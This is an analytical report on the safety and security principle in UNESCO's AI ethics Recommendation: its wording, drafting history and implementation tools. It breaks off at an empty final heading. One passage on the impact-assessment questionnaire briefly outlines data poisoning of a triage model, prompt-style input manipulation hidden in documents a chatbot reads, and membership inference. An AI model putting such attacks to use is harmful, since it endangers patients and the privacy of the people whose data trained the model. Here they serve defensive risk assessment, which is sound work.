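# The safety and security principle in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

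## What the Recommendation is and what its safety principle says

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a set of voluntary international standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation has 141 paragraphs. It opens with four broad values, such as human dignity and a flourishing environment, and ten principles that make those values more concrete. It then covers eleven policy areas in which states should act. "Safety and security" is the second of the ten principles and is set out in paragraph 27, which is two sentences long.

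The Recommendation began in November 2019, when UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of member states that meets every two years, judged it "timely and relevant" to write an international standard on the ethics of AI (UNESCO, *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2021). The Conference asked the Director-General, who heads UNESCO, to submit a draft to its next session in 2021. It also decided that the text would be a recommendation, which limited its legal force.

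### Legal status

UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) distinguishes recommendations from conventions. A convention needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify or otherwise accept it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority. States do not ratify it, but its adoption gives each member state two procedural duties: it must put the text before its competent authorities within a year of the close of the session, and it must report to UNESCO on what it has done.

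Each state chooses how to act on the Recommendation's substance. In the adopting clause, UNESCO's General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their constitutions. States face no sanction if they do nothing. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a state can lose its vote if it falls far enough behind on its budget contributions, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The Constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to the agency's education standards, still describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations that do not bind them legally.

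The duty to report is a weak check. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders (2024), in *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations*, examined how such reporting works for UNESCO's older cultural instruments, including three recommendations on which every member state must report every four years. Too few states replied to support firm regional or global conclusions, and much of what they sent was unsourced and hard to verify. The study did not cover the AI Recommendation, but that also relies on governments' reports about themselves. A vote for the text also reveals little about a government's conduct. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a news report published three days after adoption, pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries that use AI for mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rejects.

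Under paragraph 141, nothing in the Recommendation replaces or alters states' existing obligations under international law, so a government that has ratified a human rights treaty remains bound by it when it buys an AI system. The choice of verbs reflects this, since paragraph 26 states that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights", whereas the safety principle uses only "should".

### The terms the principle relies on

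In paragraph 2, UNESCO describes AI systems as systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically involves some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This description covers spam filters as well as chatbots. UNESCO does not give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology.

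The life cycle of such a system runs from research and design to disassembly and termination, and includes financing and trade as well as use and maintenance. An AI actor is any person or organisation involved in at least one of these stages, including researchers, companies and end-users. The term is somewhat narrower in the OECD's earlier *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines AI actors as those who play "an active role" in the life cycle and uses a separate term, "stakeholders", for everyone the systems affect.

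UNESCO's Recommendation has no separate category for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its provisions apply to frontier models as they do to any other AI system.

### Paragraph 27, phrase by phrase

The first sentence opens with two kinds of risk: "Unwanted harms (safety risks), as well as vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)". Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and vital signs. If the software learned mostly from the records of younger patients, it may underrate the signs of a heart attack in older ones, and some of them will wait too long. This is a safety risk, because the software harms patients while working as it was built, without any attack. Suppose the software also accepts readings from bedside monitors without checking where they come from. An intruder on the hospital's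 network could then send it false readings and push a chosen patient down the queue. This vulnerability is a security risk from the day the software is installed, even if nobody ever exploits it.

The two risks also need different remedies. Better records of elderly patients would not keep out the intruder, and a secure network would not stop the program from misjudging correct readings. But the risks are connected, because an attacker who exploits the weakness causes the patient the kind of harm that the safety half of the sentence covers. The OECD's commentary *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* makes the same connection, with the example of cars and home appliances that poor digital security can make dangerous.

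The definitions have two problems. First, "unwanted" does not specify whose wishes count. The operator of a system may intend a harm, such as a fraud committed with a chatbot's help. The victim does not want that harm but the operator does, and it need not involve any attack on the system. The natural reading is that the victim's view decides. Paragraph 14 supports this reading, since under it no person or community should suffer physical, economic, social, political, cultural or mental harm at any phase of the life cycle. Second, paragraph 27 treats a harm and a risk as the same thing. Engineers usually take a risk to be a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. Paragraph 27 mentions neither likelihood nor severity, so it offers no way to tell a large risk from a small one.

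Under the principle, harms and vulnerabilities "should be avoided and should be addressed, prevented and eliminated". The Recommendation does not define these four verbs, and they overlap. On a sensible reading, the hospital avoids a risk by not creating it, for instance by keeping the program off the open internet. It prevents a risk by adding a safeguard against it, addresses one by responding once it is discovered, and eliminates one by removing the cause. Avoiding and preventing concern future risks, while addressing concerns a risk that already exists, so together the verbs rule out treating safety as a single inspection before launch. The words "throughout the life cycle" confirm this. The duty begins in the laboratory and still applies when the hospital retires the program and must decide what to do with the patient data.

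The principle's purpose is "human, environmental and ecosystem safety and security". This is broader than what most people understand by "AI safety", which is the protection of human beings. Under the principle, water pollution from a badly controlled treatment plant would be a safety matter even if nobody fell ill.

Unlike the first sentence, which is a demand, the second is a forecast that safe and secure AI "will be enabled by" frameworks for data access that are sustainable, protect privacy, and lead to better training and validation of models on good data. Validation means checking a model against data it did not learn from. This is sound advice in the case of the heart attack patients. If hospitals could lawfully pool records without exposing anyone's identity, the developers could train the program on more elderly patients and test it on them separately. The advice is nearly irrelevant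 to the forged readings, and attackers could also target a shared pool of medical data. Poor data is one of several causes of unsafe AI, and the sentence omits the others, such as a badly chosen objective, careless installation, or staff who trust the ranking too much.

### What the paragraph leaves out

The principle states that harms "should be" prevented but does not specify who should prevent them. UNESCO's web summary of the principles adds "by AI actors", which is not in the adopted paragraph. This addition does little to settle who is responsible, because the developer, the hospital, the nurse and perhaps the bank that financed the product are all AI actors. The Recommendation already asks "all actors" in the life cycle to respect the principles (paragraph 9). It also ties responsibility for decisions to each actor's role (paragraph 42) and asks states to make sure that a person or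 legal entity can always be held to account (paragraph 35). How to divide the blame between developer and hospital remains a question for national law.

UNESCO's paragraph also sets no threshold for acceptable risk. The OECD's standard sets a vague one in principle 1.4, as revised in 2024, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, or in other adverse conditions. According to the OECD commentary, consumer protection and similar laws already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. A court or regulator could start from that. UNESCO's paragraph is not limited to "unreasonable" risks, which makes it stricter on its face and harder to apply.

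The principle also provides no test of safety, though paragraph 64 recommends that states and international bodies develop measurable standards for it. It does not rank harms by severity, so the same four verbs apply to a triage error that delays a painkiller and to one that kills a patient.

### What the surrounding paragraphs supply

Under paragraph 140 the Recommendation "needs to be understood as a whole", and several of the gaps narrow once its other provisions come in.

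Paragraphs 25 and 26, on proportionality and doing no harm, come immediately before the safety principle and add the most detail to it. Where harm is possible, paragraph 25 requires a procedure for assessing the risk and measures to prevent the harm. Paragraph 26 covers the earlier decision of whether to use AI at all. Whoever chooses a system should be able to show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects the Recommendation's basic values and human rights, suits the context, and rests on rigorous science. The hospital would therefore have to explain why it needs software to sort its patients before considering how safe the software is.

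Paragraph 26 also comes closest to ranking harms. Where a decision has effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or may be a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". UNESCO accepts in paragraph 36 that people may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it works well, provided that they keep that choice and that ultimate responsibility never passes to the machine. Life and death decisions should not go to AI systems "as a rule", a phrase that leaves room for exceptions. The wording is firmer for health care, where under paragraph 123 humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Triage is an awkward case because ranking a queue is strictly neither diagnosis nor treatment, though a patient can die because of a low place in it. The better reading is that a nurse or doctor must be able to overrule the program and must have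 the time and information to do it, which is unlikely for a clinician who approves two hundred rankings an hour.

Safety can also conflict with other principles. Paragraph 38 acknowledges that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. Publishing exactly how the triage program weighs its inputs would let patients and researchers find its errors, but would also show an intruder which reading to falsify. The same paragraph limits this balancing by entitling people to know when AI has informed a decision that affects their safety, and to ask for an explanation. The hospital therefore could not hide the program's existence from the people it ranks, though it could keep its network design secret.

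Paragraph 11 provides a general method for handling such conflicts. Those in charge should assess each situation, guided by proportionality and human rights, and will usually need to involve the people affected. Any limit on a right must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The method gives no principle automatic priority, so two hospitals could follow it in good faith and end up with different rules on disclosure.

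The remaining provisions cover what happens before a system reaches the market and after it causes harm. Under paragraph 51, AI actors should broadly test any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before releasing it, in real-world conditions if necessary. This testing is part of the Ethical Impact Assessment, for which UNESCO later published a questionnaire. Paragraph 51 is more definite than paragraph 27 because it specifies who should act and when, but it applies only if someone has already identified a potential risk to human rights, and it sets no standard for passing the tests. Under paragraph 55, states should ensure that harms are investigated and redressed, with strong enforcement, and should work with researchers against malicious uses. Malicious uses include fraud committed with a chatbot, which the definition of a security risk does not cover.

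### Whether "eliminated" can be literal

Read literally, the requirement to eliminate unwanted harms would forbid most uses of AI in medicine. If the triage program wrongly downgraded two patients in every thousand, and nurses working without it wrongly downgraded five, a hospital bound by this requirement would still have to switch the program off, and more patients would suffer. The security requirement is even harder to meet, because a hospital can repair every weakness it finds but can never show that it has found them all.

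The proportionality principle in paragraphs 25 and 26 does not quite support a weaker reading of "eliminated". It limits the use of AI to what a legitimate aim requires, but does not limit the effort that goes into safety. The word "preclude" in paragraph 25 is also about as absolute as "eliminated". A defender of the literal reading can add that UNESCO's members used weaker language in paragraph 29, where they ask AI actors to make "all reasonable efforts to minimize and avoid" discriminatory outcomes, and could have written the same of safety.

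Even so, other provisions make the literal reading hard to sustain. Paragraph 12 calls for adequate measures to "mitigate" risks. Paragraph 38 weighs safety and security against transparency, which would make no sense if they always had to prevail, and paragraph 55 provides for redress, which would be unnecessary if no harm occurred. Most importantly, paragraph 11 applies proportionality to every conflict between principles, including those involving safety. The reading that best fits the whole text is that those responsible should remove every risk they can identify and remove, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the aim and the alternatives. Human rights limit what they can accept. If a public authority finds that a system would violate those rights, paragraph 57 tells it to prohibit the use, which does eliminate the risk. Within that limit, it is up to each government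 or hospital to decide how many misjudged patients are too many.

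## How the wording changed between 2020 and 2021

The safety principle went through three main versions in thirteen months. Independent experts wrote the first in May 2020 and finished the second by September. Government experts approved the third on 25 June 2021, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted its wording of paragraph 27 unchanged that November. The most consequential cut was a sentence about "long-term AI" and "catastrophic harms", which the independent experts removed in the second version.

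### Who wrote the drafts

In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 independent experts from all of its regions, to draft the Recommendation. They worked online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the background paper for their first discussion, the experts alone would decide the content and structure of their draft, but member states would negotiate the final text.

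The experts started from twelve principles, which the background paper took from a 2019 study by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a UNESCO advisory body. Safety was not among them. "Safety and security" came thirteenth, in a supplementary list of principles from other organisations. The entry cited a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had found safety and security principles in 81% of the AI ethics documents it examined.

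The experts wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, in about six weeks. UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. It received more than 800 responses online, held regional meetings with over 500 participants and collected more than 50,000 comments in all. The experts revised their text in August and early September, and UNESCO sent the resulting *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to member states for written comments.

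Forty-eight states and two observers replied. UNESCO's staff worked the replies into the text in January and February 2021, and a new draft went to all member states in March, as UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) records. Government experts from 102 states then met online in April and June. They got through only a small part of the text in April, so they held twelve days of extra consultations before the June session. The consultations covered paragraphs 26 to 134, including both paragraphs on safety, and dealt with more than 300 proposed amendments.

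The table compares the three versions. The last three rows concern provisions that ended up in paragraph 64.

| | 15 May 2020 | 7 September 2020 | 25 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | "unintended" | "unwanted" | "unwanted" |
| Required response | avoid | avoid | avoid, address, prevent and eliminate |
| Whose safety | not specified | people, environment, ecosystems | people, environment, ecosystems |
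| Purpose of good data | no mention | better training | better training and validation |
| Governments' role | lead in "ensuring" safety | lead in "guaranteeing" safety | lead in "ensuring" safety, with other stakeholders |
| Testable standards | transparency only | safety and transparency | safety and transparency |
| Safety research | approaches to "long-term AI" | AI technologies in general | AI technologies in general, with support from business |

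### From "unintended" to "unwanted" harms

"Unintended" refers to the aims of the person who causes the harm, but "unwanted" can refer to the wishes of the person who suffers it. Suppose a manager at the hospital sets the triage program to move uninsured patients down the queue. The manager intends the harm and nobody has attacked the system, so under the May wording this is neither a safety risk nor a security risk. The September wording covers it if "unwanted" means unwanted by the patients.

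"Unwanted" also covers a case that is probably more common, in which a developer knows that the program misses heart attacks in older patients and sells it anyway. The developer does not intend their deaths but has accepted them. Those deaths are plainly unwanted, whereas lawyers could argue for a long time about whether they are "unintended".

The word "unintended" in the May wording could already cover some deliberate misuse, because a developer does not intend the fraud that a criminal commits with its chatbot. But it could not cover harm that a developer or operator intends. The experts had seen broader wording in April in UNESCO's background paper, which quoted a World Economic Forum principle against "deliberate or inadvertent harm". In September they also added a request, now in paragraph 55, that states work with researchers against malicious uses of AI. UNESCO did not explain either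 change or connect the two.

The same revision made it less clear who has to act. In May the experts wrote that the "research, design, development, deployment, and use of AI systems should avoid" harms, which pointed at least indirectly to the people doing those things. In September they wrote that harms "should be avoided", without specifying by whom, and the final text doesn't specify this either. They also broadened the principle's scope by widening the definition of an AI actor from someone with "an active role" in the life cycle to anyone involved in at least one stage, and by extending the life cycle to include trade, financing and termination.

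The May version aimed at "safety and security throughout the lifecycle of the AI system", which could mean little more than a system that runs reliably. In September, the experts broadened the principle by specifying human, environmental and ecosystem safety and adding the sentence about data access frameworks. They also moved safety from eleventh of twelve principles to second of ten, directly after proportionality, though UNESCO did not present the order as a ranking.

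### The removed words on long-term AI

The May principle ended by calling for continuous support for "strategic research" into the safety and security risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". The experts did not define long-term AI, which most naturally means future systems far more capable than those of 2020. "Different approaches" suggests that researchers should compare ways of building such systems, ideally before developers commit to one.

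In September the May sentence became a request that states continuously support "strategic research on potential safety and security risks of AI technologies". The new wording is better in some respects, because it applies to every kind of AI and says that states should support the research, whereas the May sentence did not say who should. It still covers catastrophes and future systems, but it no longer gives them priority. "Catastrophic" had been the only word in the principle about how severe a harm might be. A government that funded only studies of faulty triage software would satisfy the September sentence but not the May one.

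The words were removed by 7 September 2020, before UNESCO asked governments for written comments, so states did not strike them out in the 2021 negotiations. Governments could still have had some influence earlier, because host countries helped to organise the regional consultations and UNESCO had planned to let member states observe the meeting at which the experts revised their draft. But there is no evidence that any government objected to the sentence. In the cover note to the September draft, UNESCO wrote only that the experts had taken the consultation feedback into account. It did not say which comments led to which changes, so the reason for the removal is unknown.

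The experts removed a long-term concern about catastrophe but kept one about how people see themselves. In UNESCO's May version, the section on scope included a warning that AI could "in the long term" challenge the human "special sense of experience and consciousness", although this was "not yet the case". In September the experts kept a version of this warning, but replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the statement that this was not yet the case.

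The origin of the removed sentence is also uncertain. It may have come from the *Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles* of 2018, which the experts cited in the preamble in May, but the citation is weak evidence because it was still there in September, after the sentence had been removed. The experts' reading list also included the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter, both of which deal with the risks of advanced AI. UNESCO did not credit the sentence to any of the three. In June 2021 the negotiators moved the preamble's lists of earlier initiatives into an annex to the meeting's report, and the annex does not include the *Harmonious* principles.

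### The changes of 2021

The June 2021 text is stricter than the experts' draft of September 2020. Harms and vulnerabilities "should be avoided" in the draft, and "should be avoided and should be addressed, prevented and eliminated" in the 2021 text. The repeated "should be" suggests that someone inserted the extra verbs later. They clearly extend the duty to faults in systems already in use, but they also create the difficulty over eliminating every risk, which the draft did not have. The next principle became less strict. AI actors previously had to make "all efforts" against bias, but paragraph 29 now calls only for "all reasonable efforts".

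The other addition to paragraph 27 was "validation", so better data would serve to check models as well as train them. The September wording mentioned only training. The change brings the principle a little closer to the measurable standards in paragraph 64.

UNESCO's staff, rather than the negotiators, may have made some of these changes when they revised the text before the talks began. Paragraph 25, on proportionality, shows that this is possible. Its approved text covers harm to "communities and society at large", words absent from the September draft. But UNESCO's rapporteur for the negotiations, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, reported that states withdrew their amendments to this paragraph and approved it "as original", so the extra words were probably in the draft that states received in March.

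The rapporteur gave no reason for any change to paragraphs 27 or 64, though she recorded many other disputes. In one that bears on security, Singapore warned that a general call to share code or datasets might compromise cybersecurity if it did not state who should receive them. The meeting also rejected proposals from a few states for more references to "peace, security and stability", on the ground that the text already dealt with these matters. The rapporteur's silence about the safety paragraphs may mean that they caused no lasting disagreement, but it is unclear who proposed the new verbs.

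### Paragraph 64 in detail

The experts moved the duties of governments from the principle to paragraph 64, in the policy area on ethical governance. That paragraph's three sentences cover leadership, standards and research.

Under the first sentence, states should ensure that governments and multilateral organisations "play a leading role in ensuring the safety and security of AI systems". The May version mentioned only governments. The experts wrote "ensuring" in May and changed it to "guaranteeing" in September, but the final text went back to "ensuring". A guarantor normally has to answer for the result, so a government that guaranteed the safety of AI might face claims when a system failed. "Ensuring" is a little weaker, though the difference is small in a voluntary text. The final version also adds "with multi-stakeholder participation", which gives companies, researchers and civil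 society a part in the work while leaving the lead with public bodies.

The second sentence is the most concrete statement on safety in the Recommendation. Under it, states, international organisations and other stakeholders should develop international standards that set out "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge systems objectively and determine how far each one complies. For the triage program, such a standard might specify a set of test cases and several grades, with the highest grade for programs that wrongly downgrade fewer than one heart attack patient in a thousand. The result would be measurable because it is a number, and testable because a second laboratory could repeat the tests.

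The experts first wrote this sentence about transparency alone. In UNESCO's May 2020 text, they asked states and international organisations to "consider developing" standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. In September they deleted "consider" and added "safety". The wording on measurable, testable levels probably comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide by the engineering association IEEE that was on the experts' reading list and recommends transparency standards in very similar terms. UNESCO's drafts cite the guide in the preamble but do not credit it for this wording.

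Adding one word to an existing sentence had two awkward results. First, levels of safety are harder to define than levels of transparency. An assessor can check whether a company has disclosed its test results or explained a decision, but safety depends much more on where people use the system. An error rate that is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs could kill patients in an emergency department, so a single safety scale for all AI would mean little. Second, the sentence omits security, although the sentences before and after it mention both safety and security. Read literally, paragraph 64 calls for a standard on how often the triage program misjudges patients but not on how well it resists forged readings.

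The principle also lost some detail when it moved to paragraph 64. In May the experts had asked for "national and international standards and norms" that conform to human rights law. The final wording covers only international standards and leaves the reference to human rights to other paragraphs. It sets no deadline and does not specify which organisation should write the standards or what should happen to a system that falls short of them.

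The third sentence says that states "and business enterprises" should continuously support strategic research on the potential safety and security risks of AI. The quoted words are not in the September draft, and they matter because companies control many of the systems that researchers would need to study. However, the sentence does not include a recommendation that companies publish their findings or give outside researchers access.

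States and businesses should also encourage research into transparency, explainability, inclusion and literacy, the last two of which were added to the September text. They should do so by "putting additional funding into those areas", a phrase from a separate paragraph of the May version that dealt only with transparency and explainability. In the merged sentence, the phrase seems to apply only to these four subjects. On that reading, research on safety should receive continuous support, but the explicit request for more money does not cover it.

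## How the principle has been put into practice since 2022

UNESCO developed two tools for applying the Recommendation, launched them at a forum in Prague on 13 December 2022 and published them the following year. A public body can use the Ethical Impact Assessment to check a particular AI system, and a government can use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to review how well its laws, policies and institutions are prepared for AI. By late 2025 readiness assessments were under way in more than 70 countries, but there is little public evidence that either tool has made an AI system safer.

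### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can also use it on systems they develop. UNESCO focused on buyers because public agencies buy many of the algorithms used in sensitive public services. Officials first describe the system, explain why they prefer AI to other methods, and consider whether anyone could use it for social scoring or mass surveillance. They then work through the Recommendation's principles, beginning with safety and security in section 5.

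UNESCO advises those using the questionnaire to start it at the design stage, use the answers when they choose a supplier and draft the contract, and return to it at regular intervals after launch. This puts into practice the words "throughout the life cycle" in paragraph 27, although section 5 has no question about retiring a system.

Section 5 opens by comparing AI to cars and medicines. A new car must pass safety tests before it goes on the road, a new medicine must meet strict standards before it goes on sale, and AI should likewise comply with regulatory, technical and societal standards. Regulators set the tests and pass marks for cars and medicines, but UNESCO supplies neither for AI. The measurable standards that paragraph 64 calls for would be the natural source of both.

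UNESCO then describes three types of attack:

- **Data poisoning.** The attacker changes the data from which a model learns, or the labels on that data. Someone who relabelled heart attacks as indigestion could teach the hospital's triage program to send those patients down the queue.
- **Input manipulation.** The attacker leaves the model alone and feeds it malicious content. With a chatbot, the attacker can type the content in directly or hide it in a document or website that the chatbot will read.
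- **Membership inference.** The attacker works out whether a model learned from a particular person's data. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, the answer alone reveals that the person was a patient there.

Six main questions follow. The first three ask what the team has done to protect the system from manipulation, its training data from poisoning, and the data it processes. The fourth asks how the team would know if one of these protections had failed. It is the most searching of the six, because a team cannot answer it by listing precautions. The last two cover testing before use and retesting afterwards, including how the team tested robustness, what the results were, and which components it will test in future. A team that has never retested its system can truthfully answer "no" and continue, because none of the answers counts as a fail.

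### Rating the possible harms

The team next fills in a table with a row for each possible negative impact on safety and security. For each impact, it rates the gravity as moderate or minor, serious, critical or catastrophic, and lists who or what would suffer and over what timescale, from short-term to intergenerational. It also rates the impact's likelihood and its remediability, meaning how easily the victims could return to their earlier situation. Finally, it describes its safeguards and plans for redress, and specifies which extreme cases would warrant stopping the system immediately.

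The table supplies the ratings of severity and likelihood that paragraph 27 lacks. It also brings back the word "catastrophic", which the Ad Hoc Expert Group had removed from the principle in 2020, but with a broader meaning. UNESCO now applies it to harms that deprive even some of the affected people of the right to life or injure them irreversibly. One patient's death after a triage error is therefore catastrophic, as is an accident that kills a million people. Only the description of who would suffer distinguishes the two, and it has no numerical scale. There is also no rule for combining the ratings to decide whether to buy, change or reject a system.

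UNESCO's sample entry for a negative impact is "there is no way to detect data poisoning". This is a missing safeguard, and a team could not rate how serious it is without knowing what a poisoned system might do. The example also reflects the narrow focus of section 5, where the questions concern attacks, data and testing. None directly covers what happens if the system gives wrong answers without being attacked, staff trust it too much, or someone uses it to commit fraud.

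Other sections cover some of this. UNESCO asks in section 6, on fairness, whether the team has tested the system with different groups and whether its accuracy varied, which should expose the triage program's weakness with older patients. Section 9 covers human oversight. UNESCO also reminds teams that its questions are not exhaustive, so they can add any harm they think of to the table, but a hurried team could complete section 5 after considering only harms that begin with an attack or bad data.

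### An invented example: the benefits chatbot

Suppose a city buys a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. The supplier built it on an off-the-shelf language model from a large AI developer. One possible harm is that the chatbot wrongly tells people they do not qualify for housing benefit, so they never apply. Before launch, the city tests it on 400 past cases in which the applicant qualified, and it gives the wrong answer in 12 (3%). The city might complete the row for this harm as follows.

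| Part of the row | The city's answer | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Serious for most people; critical for a family that loses its home | City |
| Who suffers | Applicants directly; their children indirectly | City |
| Timescale | Short-term for most; long-term after an eviction | City |
| Remediability | Low, because UNESCO lists economic loss at this level, though the city could backdate payments | City |
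| Likelihood | 3% of eligible applicants in the city's test | City for the current version; developer for planned changes to the model |
| Existing safeguards | Testing before launch; a link to a human adviser | City and supplier for the chatbot; developer for the model |
| Stop immediately if | A weekly check finds more than 5% wrong refusals | City |
| Investigation and redress | Staff contact everyone affected within 30 days | City, if the supplier keeps records of conversations |
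| Preventing a repeat | The supplier corrects the chatbot; the city retests it after every change to the model | Supplier and developer |

For the likelihood entry, the city still has to turn its 3% into one of UNESCO's four ratings, which run from "low" (improbable) to "very high" (highly probable). An error is improbable for any one applicant. But if 20,000 eligible people consult the chatbot each year, about 600 will be wrongly refused, so harm to at least one person is almost certain. UNESCO does not specify which of these probabilities to rate, so the city could defend either "low" or "very high".

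The city can fill in most of the row because it can observe this harm from outside. It cannot answer several of the questions about attacks, because it does not know what the developer did to keep poisoned data out of the training set or whether an attacker could find out whose data the model learned from. The supplier probably does not know either, because it bought access to a finished model. Only the developer has the records, and one city is a small customer with little leverage to get them.

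UNESCO accepts that buyers "may be unable to answer some questions" and advises them to consult the provider and others further upstream. It also asks buyers to say whether the system uses an off-the-shelf model (its example is ChatGPT) and to list the risks that come with it. But in both of its examples of how to divide the work, the sections that the buyer can complete don't include safety and security. UNESCO suggests sending the remaining sections to suppliers during the tender, or completing them after the buyer has chosen a supplier.

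Leaving the most technical answers to the supplier is practical, but the supplier wants the sale, and section 5 has no question about whether anyone independent has checked those answers. The contract is the city's best protection. UNESCO suggests that buyers write requirements into it, so the city could demand the developer's test results and advance notice of changes to the model. The supplier can promise these only if the developer agrees to provide them.

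### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

A government can use UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) to find out whether its laws would help such a city. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, supported by a national team from government, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO. They produce a country report and a roadmap for reform. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries.

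The questions fall into five groups: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. No group is devoted to safety, and the only subheading that contains the word is "Online safety and integrity of speech", which covers hate speech and disinformation.

The questions closest to paragraph 27 are spread across the legal group. They cover whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields, whether the country has binding rules on AI, whether officials need special approval to buy an AI system, and whether the government keeps a list of certified vendors. They also cover whether any law or policy provides for monitoring and redress when AI causes harm, and whether it lets regulators or courts request information about how a system works internally. In the chatbot case, a regulator with that power might obtain information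 from the developer that the city could not.

Security gets less attention. The main indicator, which UNESCO places under data protection and privacy, is the country's score on a cybersecurity index from the website Comparitech. A general score like this is little help in judging whether an attacker could manipulate the AI systems a government uses.

For most laws and policies, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed how well they work. This is useful because a country can have a redress law that no victim has ever managed to use. The consultants examine laws, institutions and statistics but do not test AI systems. A good result therefore means that a country is better equipped to deal with unsafe AI, not that its AI is safe.

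### What the country reports found

In a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) wrote that the methodology was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries". This figure includes assessments in progress, so fewer have been completed. The projects for which UNESCO gave country numbers, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Japan and the European Commission, cover at most 57 countries, since some may have taken part in more than one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) runs a separate series of assessments, which should not be added to UNESCO's total. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these and counts ten more in progress.

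The findings UNESCO highlighted in its submission mostly concern data, skills and infrastructure. In Chile, ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and had difficulty sharing information quickly and securely. These problems are relevant to safety because good data access is expected to make AI safer (paragraph 27, second sentence). In Senegal, farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions did not work well in rural areas or local languages. UNESCO presented this as a problem of inclusion and scientific quality, but it is also a safety risk, because a farmer who follows bad advice could lose a crop.

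Other findings have a weaker link to safety. Only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, Indonesia spent 0.2% of its national income on research and development, and 17% of rural Kenyans had an internet connection, compared with 44% of urban Kenyans. Shortages of skills and research money make it harder for a country to test AI systems itself. However, the commission had asked UNESCO about AI in science and innovation, so this selection of findings is a poor guide to how much the full reports contain on safety.

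El Salvador's assessment deals more directly with security. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws give its AI framework strong legal support. Such laws can oblige a public agency to protect its systems, but their existence does not show that it has done so. MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* emphasises that report's praise for the kingdom's "strong progress" in adopting AI responsibly.

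UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) followed on 23 November 2025, four years after the Recommendation was adopted. UNESCO and the Indian IT ministry launched India's report in 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact*. The government's IndiaAI Mission had helped develop the report. Ministries are more likely to act on a report they helped write, but their involvement also gives the assessors a reason to soften criticism.

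### Activity and evidence of safety

Most of the published information about these tools describes activity. UNESCO lists countries assessed, consultations held and reports published, along with a peer review at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. This information shows that governments are interested in the Recommendation, but not whether AI harms fewer people.

Evidence of safety in the chatbot case might be a drop in wrong refusals from 3% to 1% after the assessment led the supplier to make changes, or a purchase that the city cancelled because the developer would not answer its questions. Published assessments would help researchers find such cases and compare the harms officials expected with those that occurred. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish their completed Ethical Impact Assessments, but the bodies can keep them private.

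The Recommendation's influence on national rules is also hard to measure. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), an Arabic-language report by China's state news agency, quotes Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, who described the AI ethics principles that Saudi Arabia launched in 2022 as consistent with the Recommendation. He added that the country had launched a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026. Saudi Arabia might have adopted similar rules without UNESCO, and a risk framework makes systems safer only if agencies change what they build or buy because of it. Alghamdi also reported that more than a million people had been trained in the basics of AI, which is again a measure of activity.

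Governments' periodic reports to UNESCO are unlikely to show whether the tools improve safety and security, because states write them about themselves. A better test would compare similar public bodies that did and did not use the Ethical Impact Assessment, and count the errors, attacks and complaints that followed. The European Commission is supporting a project to pilot both tools in 18 countries, which could provide data for this comparison if participants record what happens after launch. Without such a comparison, the case for the tools rests on the reasonable but untested assumption that officials who must answer questions about attacks and testing will overlook fewer risks.

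### The Riyadh declaration

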